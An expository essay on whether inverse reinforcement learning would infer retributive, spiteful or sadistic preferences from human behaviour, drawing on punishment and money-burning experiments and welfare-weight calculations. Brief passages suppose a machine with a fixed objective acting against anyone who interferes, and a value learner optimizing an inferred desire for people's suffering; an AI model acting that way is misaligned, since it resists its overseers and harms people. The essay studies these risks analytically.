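# Retributive and sadistic preferences in values inferred by inverse reinforcement learning

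## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what a preference for suffering is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone wants from what they do. Suppose an IRL program observes one episode. A man has cheated a woman out of £10 in a trade. She will never deal with him again, and nobody else will learn what she does next. She can walk away, or she can pay £2 to make him lose £6, none of which goes to her. She pays, and the program must infer what she wanted.

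Several accounts fit her behaviour. She may want him to suffer because he deserves it, or she may enjoy other people's losses, whoever they are. She may have misread the offer and thought she would get the £6. She may have acted in a temper and regretted it by the evening. Or she may have a habit of hitting back that serves her well in a small town, where people meet again, but doesn't help her here. The episode is invented, but Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, quotes a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues which reports that players in economic games take revenge even on partners they know they will not meet again. Some AI researchers have proposed that future systems should learn human values from human behaviour. If such a system settled on the first account of the woman, it would count "this man suffers" among the things that are good for her.

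### From reward to behaviour, and back again

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as the woman being £10 down, knowing who cheated her and having the offer in front of her. An *action* is something she can do in that state, here either paying or walking away. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes how somebody behaves. The *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it. The *value* of an action is its immediate reward plus the reward expected afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

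That last definition matters for revenge. If the woman were going to trade with the man every week, paying £2 today might teach him not to cheat and so earn her money later. A reward function that counted only her own money could then explain why she paid. In a single encounter it can't, unless she wrongly believes they will trade again.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward function and the program finds a policy. The reward function is easy to write for chess, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0 (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the opposite direction, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Economists had by then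 spent years on a closely related problem, estimating people's tastes from their sequences of choices.

Calling behaviour "optimal" makes an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do, and nobody can infer a reward from behaviour without some assumption of this kind. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the behavioural model. It is also called the *planner*, meaning the assumed process, biases included, that turns a reward function into behaviour. If the planner never errs, the woman cannot have wanted only money, since walking away would have left her £2 richer. But the same planner gives absurd results in other cases. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, notes that a machine that assumed perfect rationality might conclude from a chess player's losing move that the player preferred to lose.

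Many IRL methods therefore assume a planner that sometimes errs. One of the most common is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options exponentially more often:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each action by its sum over all available actions gives probabilities that add up to one. The coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, so behaviour carries no information about what the person wants. As β grows, the person gets closer to always choosing the best action.

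Say that the woman's reward function counts her own money and nothing else, at one unit to the pound. Walking away then has value 0 and paying has value −2. With β at 0.5 she would pay about 27 times in 100, with β at 1 about 12 times in 100, and with β at 3 about once in 400. A designer who assumes a low β has built a program that can put the payment down to chance and go on treating her as someone who cares only about money. Under a high β chance is a poor explanation, and a reward function on which the man's loss is worth something to her becomes much more plausible. (Only the product of β and value enters the formula, so doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β.)

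Ramachandran and Amir made the inference Bayesian in 2007. The program starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed acts under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. This gives a probability distribution over what the woman may want, so the program doesn't have to choose one reward function based on a single payment.

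The Boltzmann formula has two different justifications, and the difference matters for revenge. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) draws on earlier work that derives the formula by assuming that the agent starts out indifferent between its options and has limited energy for finding out which is best. On that reading, the worse choices are errors. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same formula by assuming that a person always chooses the best option but has reasons the observer cannot see. Because the formula is the same in both cases, the observer cannot use it to tell an error from a choice made for a hidden reason, and the woman's payment could be either.

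### Why anyone would learn values from behaviour

People are bad at writing down objectives. Rawat and Rust repeat a 2017 complaint by Paul Christiano and colleagues that reinforcement learning gives no guidance on which reward function would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Similarly, a driver balances speed, safety, comfort and many other things, and Abbeel and Ng observe in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it may be hard to specify exactly how these trade off. It is much easier to record an expert driver and infer the trade-offs.

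Russell argues for learning from behaviour because he considers fixed objectives dangerous. He expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed and incomplete objective to pursue that objective as written, whatever its designers meant, and to take steps against anyone who interferes. He illustrates the problem by remarking that people who get three wishes from a genie always use the third to undo the first two. His alternative rests on three principles, which he set out in *Human Compatible* (2019) and restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences, it is uncertain at the start about what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

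In *If We Succeed*, Russell's definition of "behaviour" includes inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures. By this definition, a prison is evidence about human preferences, just as a hospital is. The three principles do not limit these preferences to kind ones. Russell lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the open problems for his approach, and he has discussed ill will between people separately.

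### One task, or everything a person wants

How worrying this is depends on how much the designers want the system to learn. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The model captures how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. A driver's feelings about a man who cheated him hardly show in his choice between a steep road and a slow one, and they are not needed to plan routes.

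Paul Christiano, in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, places work of this kind on a spectrum from narrow to ambitious. A narrow learner infers the subgoals a person is currently pursuing, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious learner infers her preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to go on pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. Rohin Shah, in *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the aim of the ambitious version as learning, from human behaviour, an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about and that an AI system then maximizes.

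A reward function of that scope has to cover how people feel about one another. Christiano says people often give inconsistent answers about how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts that there is a single "what I want" to be found in many such cases. Shah's version adds a difficulty, because it is meant to let the system do better than people can do for themselves. Lack of money, lack of time and second thoughts limit an angry person's revenge. A system that optimized the same reward function more capably would overcome at least some of those limits.

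A reward function inferred in one setting can also be applied in others. Ng and Russell called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Transferability is useful for a driving program, since what it learns on one road should hold on the next, but it is a drawback when the program has inferred a desire to see somebody suffer. A number inferred from a £2 fee would still apply where the stakes were far higher.

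Ambitious value learning is not an established engineering programme. Christiano's impression was that most practitioners did not regard it even as a long-term research goal, and Shah, in the discussion below his post, said he meant to argue that it was difficult and probably the wrong target. Narrow learning can also infer a preference for suffering. An assistant that helps someone write to a former partner could correctly infer that the letter is meant to wound, though that inference would apply only to the letter.

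### Four reasons for hurting someone

Harmful acts can be evidence of different desires. A *retributive preference* is a desire that a wrongdoer suffer because they deserve it, apart from any later benefit. Buhler describes a person who thinks someone deserves to suffer, tries to make that suffering more likely and finds it fair when it happens, without necessarily enjoying it. If the woman in the trade is like this, she would pay nothing to hurt a stranger.

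A *spiteful preference* is a desire for someone else to be worse off, even if this also makes oneself worse off. It need not involve a belief that the other person deserves it. Buhler gives the example of someone who eats more meat, and is louder about liking it, just to enjoy how much this upsets a vegetarian. He calls this "spiteful sadism" because the meat-eater wants the vegetarian to be upset, and he reserves pure spite for wanting to frustrate another's wishes as an end in itself, though he says the two are barely different.

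A person with a *sadistic preference* desires another's suffering for its own sake or for the pleasure it gives. For example, some internet trolls send flashing images to people with photosensitive epilepsy, hoping to trigger a seizure. Buhler finds it hard to explain this without some sadistic motive.

*Instrumental harm* is harm that someone does as a means to something else, such as deterrence, status or safety, without any desire for suffering. The statement "I have humiliated others to keep them in line" describes this kind of harm, but it comes from a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure sadistic impulses. Buhler objects to the statement's inclusion because a person could agree with it without enjoying humiliating others.

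Buhler uses "sadism" more widely, for any intrinsic preference that there be more suffering, whether or not it depends on desert or brings pleasure. The narrower vocabulary is more useful for studying IRL. A retributive preference depends on what the other person did, and a learner that merged retributive and sadistic preferences would lose that condition. Many people would also defend their retributive preferences on reflection, which is harder to imagine of the epilepsy troll.

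Buhler's distinction between sadistic preferences and behaviour that only looks sadistic applies here without adjustment. His main example is a bullfighting crowd, which looks cruel as it watches a bull charge in vain until somebody stabs it to death. He thinks a lack of empathy for the bull, together with enjoyment of an impressive spectacle, could explain the crowd's behaviour quite well. An indifferent spectator's reward function gives zero weight to the bull's pain and positive weight to the show, while a sadistic spectator's gives positive weight to the pain itself. Both attend the fight, and their choices would differ only if someone offered a bloodless fight that was just as impressive, which the indifferent spectator would accept and the sadistic one would find disappointing. The same test works for instrumental harm, since someone who harms only as a means would switch to a painless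 method that worked equally well. Everyday behaviour seldom includes such a clear choice.

Buhler's essay infers real sadism from cases where other motives seem insufficient to explain the behavior. Surveys in which people admit to enjoying hurting others give this some support, but a reader who can think of more alternative motives will find less sadism in the cases. The distinction between real sadism and harm done for other motives holds however common real sadism is.

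### Recording a desire and acting on it

Whether IRL would produce a system that wants people to suffer depends on two questions. The first is whether the learner infers a desire for harm, that is, whether it assigns the woman a reward function in which the man's suffering counts in favour of an outcome. It might wrongly attribute cruelty to a spectator who merely likes a show, or wrongly treat an act of revenge as a mistake even though the woman would still endorse it years later.

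The other question is whether the system acts on the preferences it has inferred. A probation officer may know exactly how a client would like to hurt his former wife, and that knowledge is useful because the officer does not intend to help him. Russell's first principle, read literally, does not separate knowing a preference from acting on it, because the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences. A designer who wants that separation has to build it in. A system can also act on preferences it has inferred incorrectly. Skalse and Abate note that when engineers use IRL only to imitate someone, the inferred preferences need not match the person's real ones as long as they help the imitation. Such a program could keep paying £2 to hurt cheats even if it had inferred the wrong reason for the woman's payments.

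## What people do when they can hurt others, and why they do it

Economists have put thousands of people in roughly the position of the cheated woman. Players can pay to make another player lose money, but they receive none of what that player loses. The economists keep the players anonymous and count how many pay anyway. The experiments are designed to remove some of the practical reasons people often have to retaliate in ordinary life.

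### Paying to punish

Much of this work uses the public goods game, which models joint efforts that people can benefit from without helping, such as a neighbourhood watch. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a version played by 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a group project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens on every token put in, and a player who cares only about money will keep all 20. Each player ends up with 20 tokens if everyone does that, compared with 32 if everyone contributes everything.

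The players then see what the others contributed and can assign each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target. The woman faced the same ratio, as she could pay £2 to make her target lose £6.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter made the game famous in 2002. As Sigmund (2007) describes their design, groups played six rounds without punishment and then six with it. Contributions fell in the first six rounds and rose quickly to almost 100 per cent in the last six, even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups so that nobody met the same player twice. Fehr and Gächter reported that more than eight in ten players punished somebody at least once. They called this behaviour altruistic punishment because, if a punished free rider (someone who takes from the project without contributing) started to contribute, the benefit went to strangers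 in later rounds.

The word "altruistic" here describes the effect of punishment, not its motive. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, define altruism by behaviour rather than psychology, as costly acts that benefit others economically. A player therefore counts as an altruistic punisher whether they hope the next group will do better or hope the free rider will suffer. Either motive can lead a player to spend the same tokens on the same target, so a learner that sees only the spending cannot tell which motive the player has.

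People also pay to punish wrongs done to somebody else. In a game that Fehr and Fischbacher describe, an allocator holds 100 units and can give any part of them to a recipient who has nothing. A third player, who has 50 units and no stake in the division, can spend units to punish the allocator, who loses three for each one spent. Fifty-five per cent of third players punished allocators who gave away less than half, and they took more from those who gave less. Between 70 and 80 per cent of recipients expected this punishment.

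The ultimatum game, an older design, gives the victim a cruder way to punish. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Fehr and Fischbacher report that responders very often reject offers of less than a quarter of the sum, in many cultures and at high stakes. In some of the experiments they review, up to three months' income was at stake.

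People other than students in rich countries also behave this way. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich and colleagues (2006) tested 1,762 adults in 15 populations. In every population, some people paid to punish, and they did so more as the division became more unequal, although the amount of punishment varied widely between populations.

How much people punish depends partly on what it costs them. Egas and Riedl (2008) recruited an unusually broad range of participants and varied both the cost to the punisher and the amount taken from the target. The ratio between the two strongly affected how much people punished, and cooperation survived only when punishing was cheap and the damage was large. This is some evidence that punishers want something and weigh it against their money, since a reflex would presumably be less sensitive to cost.

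How often people punish also depends on whether anyone has provoked them. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* describes pilot experiments in which groups of five rarely punished, because most groups contained no defector. A program trained on records from those groups could not have distinguished forgiving players from players who had nobody to punish. The experimenters then moved to groups of ten, which nearly always included some defectors.

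### Punishing people who had cooperated

Herrmann and colleagues found that players paid to punish free riders and also people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more. They call the second kind antisocial punishment. If people punished only free riders, a learner could draw the fairly reassuring conclusion that they dislike cheats and will pay to discourage cheating.

The extent of antisocial punishment varied widely between cities. In Boston, players spent an average of 0.96 tokens on punishing someone who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens when the gap was 11 to 20. They spent very little on punishing people who had contributed as much as they had or more. In cities such as Muscat and Athens, antisocial punishment was common, and in some participant pools people punished generous players as harshly as free riders. The punishment of free riders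 differed much less between cities. Average contributions ranged from 90 per cent of the endowment in Boston to 29 per cent in Athens, and were lower where antisocial punishment was higher. In five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish did not significantly raise cooperation.

Revenge explains part of antisocial punishment. Players who had been punished in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, and this effect was highly significant across the whole sample and in seven of the cities taken separately. Players did not know who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was a high contributor, since high contributors are the most likely to punish free riders. A player who punishes the most generous member of the group may therefore be retaliating against the person he thinks punished him. A learner given the record of contributions and punishments, but no model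 of that guess, could easily infer that he dislikes generosity.

That conclusion would not always be wrong, because Herrmann and colleagues list several other possible motives. Some people resent do-gooders who make them look bad. Others want to finish ahead of the rest, and each token spent on punishment helps them do so by taking three from the target. Some may have been trying to push a contributor of 12 tokens up to 20, which would make the punishment instrumental harm. This could have earned them more later, as the groups stayed together for ten rounds. In most cities, players punished targets less if they had contributed more, as one would expect if some of them wanted to raise contributions. The data do not show how much each motive mattered.

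Anger seems to play a part for both punishers and the people they punish. Hopfensitz and Reuben found in *The Importance of Emotions for the Effectiveness of Social Punishment* that anger also leads punished people to retaliate. In their experiment, punishment deterred people effectively only when they also felt emotions such as guilt, which subdued their desire to retaliate.

The differences between cities matter when learning "human values" from a sample of people. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. This is a correlation across 16 groups of undergraduates, and one group cannot represent a whole country. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that most earlier research on punishment used the kinds of participant pool where antisocial punishment is rare.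 A learner trained on those experiments would have inferred that antisocial punishment is less common than the wider evidence suggests.

### Burning other people's money

Punishment in the public goods game usually follows a provocation, or what looks like one. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) describes an experiment without provocation. Its 116 participants, mostly students, sat in groups of four behind large screens and gambled on numbers drawn by a computer. Two of the four also received extra money because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew this. After the betting, the favoured players had about £11 on average and the others about £6. Each player could then pay to destroy the others' money, at a price of between 2p and 25p for every pound destroyed. Nobody could gain money by doing so, and each player decided only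 once, so there was no later round to prepare for.

Zizzo and Oswald report that 62.5 per cent of participants burned other people's money, and that players lost an average of 48.7 per cent of their earnings this way. They had assumed that a price of 25p for each pound destroyed would nearly stop the burning. At that price, the average amount each player destroyed fell to about £3.15, from about £5.60 at the lower prices, but the decision whether to burn at all was unrelated to the price. Egas and Riedl, by contrast, found that punishers were sensitive to cost. The difference is most likely because nearly all of Zizzo and Oswald's prices were very low. Even 25p in the pound is cheaper than the one-for-three rate in the public goods game.

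Much of the burning looks like a protest about fairness. Most players burned at least as much of a richer player's money as of a poorer one's. Players without gifts destroyed others' gift money almost pound for pound, but burned much less of what others had won by betting. In *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, Zizzo (2000) describes related experiments in which players in different positions developed conflicting ideas about what people deserved. Arbitrarily disadvantaged players targeted money that others had received arbitrarily, whereas advantaged players were at least as aggressive towards money that others had earned.

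None of this amounts to a retributive preference, although retribution also concerns what people deserve, because the favoured players had done nothing wrong. The players who destroyed the money were objecting to its undeserved distribution, and the rules gave them no other way to correct it. Many might have preferred to transfer the surplus to someone poorer if they could.

The favoured players had a different reason to burn, which was that they expected an attack. One of them wrote on the questionnaire that he had known he would be "fried by the other players", and so he "fried them first". Zizzo, in *Fear the Evil Eye*, tested how much this sort of expectation matters by carrying out the decision of just one player, whom he picked at random after everyone had decided. If a player's decision counted, nobody else's did, so there was no attack to answer in advance. Almost half of the participants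 still burned money and destroyed about 23 per cent of the others' earnings. That is fewer people than the 62.5 per cent in the earlier experiment, though most of the burning seems to have survived the change. (The amounts are harder to compare, since in the earlier design three people could burn the same victim's money.)

The remaining motive might be envy, a sense of fairness or plain spite. The joy-of-destruction game comes closer to isolating spite. Over repeated rounds, two players with endowments simultaneously decide how much of each other's money to destroy. In one treatment in *The pleasure of being nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) had the computer also destroy money at random, so that players could pass off deliberate damage as chance. Players destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of decisions in this treatment. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute this to a visceral pleasure in being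 nasty.

Their explanation is plausible, but the game does not establish it. A player who loses money cannot tell whether the other player or the computer took it, and a player who suspects the other has a reason to retaliate, or to strike before the next loss. The 40 per cent figure also counts decisions rather than people, so a fairly small number of persistent destroyers could account for much of it. *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2011) used a one-shot version of the game, which rules out revenge for earlier rounds. People still destroyed more when their choice could be mistaken for chance.

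The effect of hiding matters for value learning whatever the motive is. People hold back when others can identify them, so a learner that watched them mostly in public would underestimate how often they would do harm in private. But a person who is ashamed of being nasty may care about the shame too, so what she does when nobody can blame her is not obviously a better guide to what she wants.

### Choosing cruelty

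Money games measure cruelty indirectly. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) measured it more directly in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*. They told participants that the study was about tolerance for unpleasant jobs and gave them a choice between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets and holding a hand in ice water. Those who chose to kill dropped live bugs, each with a name, into what looked like a grinder. A hidden barrier kept the bugs safe. About 27 per cent of the 71 participants chose to kill bugs, and people who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to do so.

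The choice alone is weak evidence of cruelty, since somebody could pick the bugs just because they hate cold water and toilets. The link with the questionnaire is stronger evidence, and so is a second experiment in which participants could blast loud noise at an opponent who had never provoked them. People with various unpleasant personality traits attacked this opponent when it was easy, but only the more sadistic ones were willing to work through a boring task for the chance.

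Willingness to work is a useful measure, as willingness to pay is in the money games. If someone puts up with tedium to hurt a person who has done nothing to her and cannot benefit her, most explanations other than a wish to hurt seem strained. However, only a minority of participants did this, the samples were small and probably mostly students, and the behaviour was linked to scores on a personality scale. Most people will punish a cheat under the right conditions, but nothing in these experiments suggests that most would seek out an innocent person to hurt.

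### Desert or deterrence

Costly punishment is common enough that a system learning from human behaviour would come across it. Whether the system should infer a retributive preference depends on why people punish, and the obvious alternative motive is deterrence.

People may punish for the benefit of others even when an experiment ensures that the same players never meet again. Elster (2005) points out that if A punishes B for defecting, B may cooperate in a later game with somebody else, which benefits that person but not A. Fehr and Fischbacher observed this effect in an ultimatum game with ten rounds and a new partner each time. Proposers whose offer had just been rejected raised their next offer by 7 per cent of the available sum. A responder who rejects a low offer might therefore care only about the next responder, and have no desire for the proposer to suffer.

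People may also punish strangers out of habit, because they have learned to punish acquaintances and cannot stop doing so in a laboratory. Fehr and Fischbacher tested a similar idea with ultimatum games in which proposers sometimes knew how the responder had treated earlier offers. Responders demanded more than 4 of the 10 units on average when they could benefit from a tough reputation, and about 3 when they could not. Of the 94 responders, 82 per cent demanded more when their record was visible, and the rest kept their demands roughly constant. So most people understood when toughness would bring them better offers, but they still rejected low offers when it wouldn't. This is evidence against the idea that people punish strangers because they mistake a one-off encounter for a repeated one. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they know the difference but still feel anger that evolved,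 or that they acquired, among people they would meet again.

A more direct test is to hide the punishment. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes a public goods experiment with an "unobserved" treatment, in which players did not learn about the punishment until the last period was over. People punished about as much as they did in the ordinary version. But the players did eventually find out, so a punisher might have hoped that the punishment would do some good later.

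In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) let people punish someone who would never find out. Hidden punishment cannot teach its target a lesson, but both victims and uninvolved observers used it frequently. Participants also reported their motives. Those who said they wanted to deter punished more in the way that deterrence would require, but people's reports of wanting retribution did not predict how much hidden punishment they used.

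Crockett and colleagues conclude that people have a preference for pure retribution. Deterrence can hardly explain hidden punishment, so at least some of it must come from a desire that does not depend on later good behaviour. It is less certain that this desire is retributive, because punishment in these games takes money from someone with an unfairly large share, which also makes the outcome more equal and may satisfy envy. The mismatch between how people punished and the motives they reported could mean that they don't recognise their own vindictiveness, or that some of the hidden punishment had another motive.

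Criminal sentencing also separates the motives, because the sentence that deters a crime can differ from the one the offender deserves. Deterring a crime that the police rarely detect takes a heavier penalty, to make up for the small chance of being caught, whereas a deserved sentence depends only on how bad the act was. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, asked 336 people to judge crimes that varied in both seriousness and likelihood of detection. The sentences followed the seriousness of the offence and its moral gravity, and hardly depended on how likely detection was or how common the crime was. A further study with 329 people supported the same conclusion.

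In Carlsmith and colleagues' last study, the 351 participants said they strongly favoured deterrence as a reason for punishing, but the sentences they chose still depended on what offenders deserved. This makes it hard to settle the matter by asking people, and the designer of a value learner has to choose which evidence to use. A system that learned from what participants said would infer that they wanted less crime, while one that learned from their sentences would infer that they wanted offenders to get what they deserve. Carlsmith and colleagues give good reason to think that the sentences are the better guide to what moved people at that moment. But participants who were shown the discrepancy might still decide that deterrence was the reason they wanted to act on.

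Someone who recommends a sentence on paper also gives up no money and hurts nobody, which limits what one can infer about desire. A person who thinks a robber should get five years may be applying a rule about proportion, with no wish to see the robber suffer. People do pay real money for hidden punishment, but the games that measure this mix envy with a wish to see people get what they deserve. The two kinds of evidence support each other to some degree, because it would be odd if envy explained the hidden punishment and an emotionless rule explained the sentences. The most reasonable reading is that many people have retributive preferences in the sense used here, but that the strength of those preferences, apart from envy and other motives, is unknown.

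### Whether the laboratory exaggerates

The sharpest criticism is of the evidence that witnesses punish unfairness. *Do humans really punish altruistically* describes an experiment designed to avoid several artefacts that might have inflated earlier results. Victims of unfair treatment still punished the person responsible, but witnesses did not. The witnesses mostly felt envy of the selfish player's gains, and little moral anger.

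One suspected source of artefacts is a common procedure in which participants say in advance how they would respond to every division an allocator might make. They have to predict their own anger, and people are poor at predicting their emotions. Participants who see a long list of possible offences may also think they ought to punish some of them. In a second experiment, run on two separate samples, the same research group found that errors in predicting emotions could plausibly account for the earlier evidence of altruistic punishment by third parties.

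These results conflict with the finding that 55 per cent of third players punished in the game that Fehr and Fischbacher describe, and with how observers behaved in the experiment by Crockett and colleagues. The evidence that victims retaliate is much stronger, since even the critics found it. For value learning, the evidence firmly supports attributing vengeful behaviour to people who have been wronged, but it gives weaker support for thinking that uninvolved people want wrongdoers to suffer on principle.

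Misunderstanding could also inflate the numbers, since a confused participant might burn money without meaning to. Zizzo and Oswald found that 62.3 per cent of the 106 participants who seemed from their questionnaires to have understood the rules burned money, practically the same share as in the full sample. In about half of the sessions, the experimenters also gave an extra spoken explanation stressing that nobody could profit by eliminating someone else's winnings. Among those 106 participants, 58 per cent burned money with the explanation and 67 per cent without it, so confusion may account for a few cases, although the amount burned was higher with the explanation.

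People may also do what the experiment seems to invite, and this worry is harder to dismiss. Zizzo and Oswald used neutral wording and never told anyone to burn. But they encouraged participants to practise beforehand, for at least ten minutes according to the spoken reminder, on a screen whose main function was to remove other people's money. After that much practice, participants may well feel that the experimenters want them to use it. In other studies, the experimenters made sure they could not link choices to the people who made them. Elster mentions designs of this kind, as do Fehr and Fischbacher. Anonymity removes the fear of being judged, but participants are still given an unusual option and asked to consider it.

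For this reason the percentages measure how many people will harm someone in a setting designed to let them do so with little sacrifice or risk. They are poor estimates of how often people harm others in daily life, where someone who wants revenge usually has more to lose and other things to do. A system trained on everyday records would encounter far fewer such acts, and each would have more possible motives.

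The harm is also mild. Apart from the bugs and the noise, these experiments measure losses of money, usually money that the victim had received within the previous hour. Someone who pays to reduce another person's winnings shows that she wants him to have less. She may also want him to feel bad, but the payment isn't evidence of that, and in the hidden punishment experiment he would not have known about the deduction. Counting every deducted token as suffering that the player wanted to cause would greatly overstate the players' cruelty. In the Warwick experiment, Zizzo and Oswald guaranteed everyone £3 for taking part, so a player would still go home with £3 even if the other three did all they could to reduce his winnings.

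## How a harmful choice becomes a negative weight on someone's welfare

To infer what someone wants from the tokens she deducts, a learner needs a formula that links the two. The simplest one sets her utility equal to her own payoff plus w times the other person's payoff. The number w is her *welfare weight* for him. At w = 1 she cares about his money as much as her own, and at w = 0 she doesn't care about it at all. At w = −1 she values each pound he loses as much as a pound she gains.

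### From one punishment to a weight

Suppose she can pay 1 token to take 3 from him, the usual rate in the public goods experiments. Punishing him changes her utility by −1 − 3w, which is positive only if w is below −1/3. A player with w = −0.2 also gains utility from his losses, but she would gain only 0.6 from taking 3 tokens, less than the 1 she pays.

Boltzmann rationality converts this change into a probability of punishing. A player with w = −0.5 gains 0.5 by punishing, so at β = 2 she punishes with probability 0.73. A player with w = 0 loses 1 and punishes with probability 0.12, by mistake or for some reason that the formula does not cover. The first player is therefore about six times as likely to punish. If a learner considers only these two weights and starts with even odds, one punishment raises its probability for w = −0.5 to 0.86, and two more raise it to 0.996.

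Few people would start from even odds, and the starting point makes a large difference. These are the probabilities of w = −0.5 for a learner that starts at 1 in 2 and for one that considers spite rare:

| What the learner observes | Starting at 1 in 2 | Starting at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One punishment | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| One punishment and one refusal to punish | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Three punishments | 0.996 | 0.70 |

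After one punishment, the second learner still rates the player as almost certainly indifferent to the other's money. After three, it too rates spite as more likely, because the calculation treats each punishment as independent evidence. If all three came from one bad evening or the same misreading of the rules, they are little more evidence of spite than a single punishment.

Choices at a single price cannot show how negative the weight is. When one token destroys three of another player's, a player with w = −1 punishes with probability 0.98 and a player with w = −2 practically always, so their records look the same. The learner needs choices made at different prices. Paying c to destroy d makes sense only if w is below −c/d. In Zizzo and Oswald's money-burning experiment, destroying a pound cost between 2p and 25p. Someone who burned at 2p needed a weight only just below −0.02, and someone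 who burned at 25p needed one only just below −0.25. The result is good evidence that many people's weights were negative in that setting, if the formula is right, but it is no evidence that the weights were large.

The size of the stakes also affects the inference. The cheated woman who paid £2 to take £6 faced the same ratio, so her threshold is also −1/3. But doubling the amounts doubles the difference in value between her options, so with β still at 2 per pound, her one payment moves the learner from even odds to a probability of 0.98. This follows from the formula's assumption that people choose more consistently when more is at stake.

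A single weight for everybody also misdescribes a retributive punisher. Suppose a player punishes three cheats and declines to punish three strangers at the same price. A learner that allows her only one weight assigns a probability of 0.87 to w = −0.5 and predicts that she will punish the next stranger with a probability of about 0.65, so it mistakes her desire for retribution for general malice. If she spares ten strangers instead, the probability of w = −0.5 drops below 1 in 500, and the learner treats the three punishments as errors and misses the desire altogether. Separate weights for cheats and for everybody else would fit her behaviour, but the designer has to think of letting the weight depend on what the other person did.

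### Motives the formula leaves out

These calculations assume that the player cares only about her own money and his. If something else influences her choices, a learner with only those two terms will attribute its effect to w.

Competitiveness is the hardest case. A player may have no feelings about other people's money as such but like to be ahead, valuing each token of her lead as much as a token in hand. Her utility is own + (own − other), which equals 2 × (own − 0.5 × other). She makes the same choices as the player with w = −0.5, only more reliably, since doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β. Unless the learner already knows how reliable she is, it can't tell the two descriptions apart, however many of her choices it observes. The descriptions still differ in what would please her, because under the competitive one she would have no wish for anyone to lose anything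 if she were playing alone.

Envy is easier to separate from spite because it depends on who is ahead. Suppose a player has w = 0 but loses 0.75 units of utility for every token by which someone else is ahead of her. A free rider leads her by 10 tokens. Paying 1 token to take 3 from him narrows the gap by 2, which is worth 1.5 to her, so she gains 0.5 overall. A spiteful player with w = −0.5 gains the same amount, so a learner without a term for envy will infer a weight of −0.5 from the envious player's punishments. The two players would behave differently towards someone poorer than themselves, because the spiteful player would still gain 0.5 by punishing him, while the envious player would have no reason to.

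A dislike of unfairness can produce much stranger results. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects 90 cents out of a dollar gives up 90 cents to take 10 from the proposer. A learner whose model has only two terms can explain this as a deliberate choice only if w is below −9, which would imply more malice than is needed to explain any of the money burning at Warwick. The obvious explanation is that she dislikes being unfairly favoured.

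Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, taught people to reject unequal offers. In their first experiment, 200 participants responded to offers for themselves, then on behalf of a "Teacher", then for themselves again. After each decision for the Teacher, they learned whether the Teacher would have accepted or rejected the offer. One group's Teacher usually rejected offers that gave the Teacher too little. The other group's Teacher usually also rejected offers that gave the Teacher too much, and participants in this group later rejected such offers to themselves more often. Both groups became more likely to reject offers that gave them too little, and neither changed its response to even splits.

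Zhang and colleagues then compared two explanations of how participants had learned. In the first, participants learned separately for each kind of offer whether rejecting it brought approval. In the second, they inferred how strongly the Teacher disliked being behind (an "envy" parameter) and being ahead (a "guilt" parameter). The second explanation fitted better, so people seem to do something like inverse reinforcement learning when they learn from someone else's punishments. Participants later acted on the preference they had inferred, although nobody required them to adopt it.

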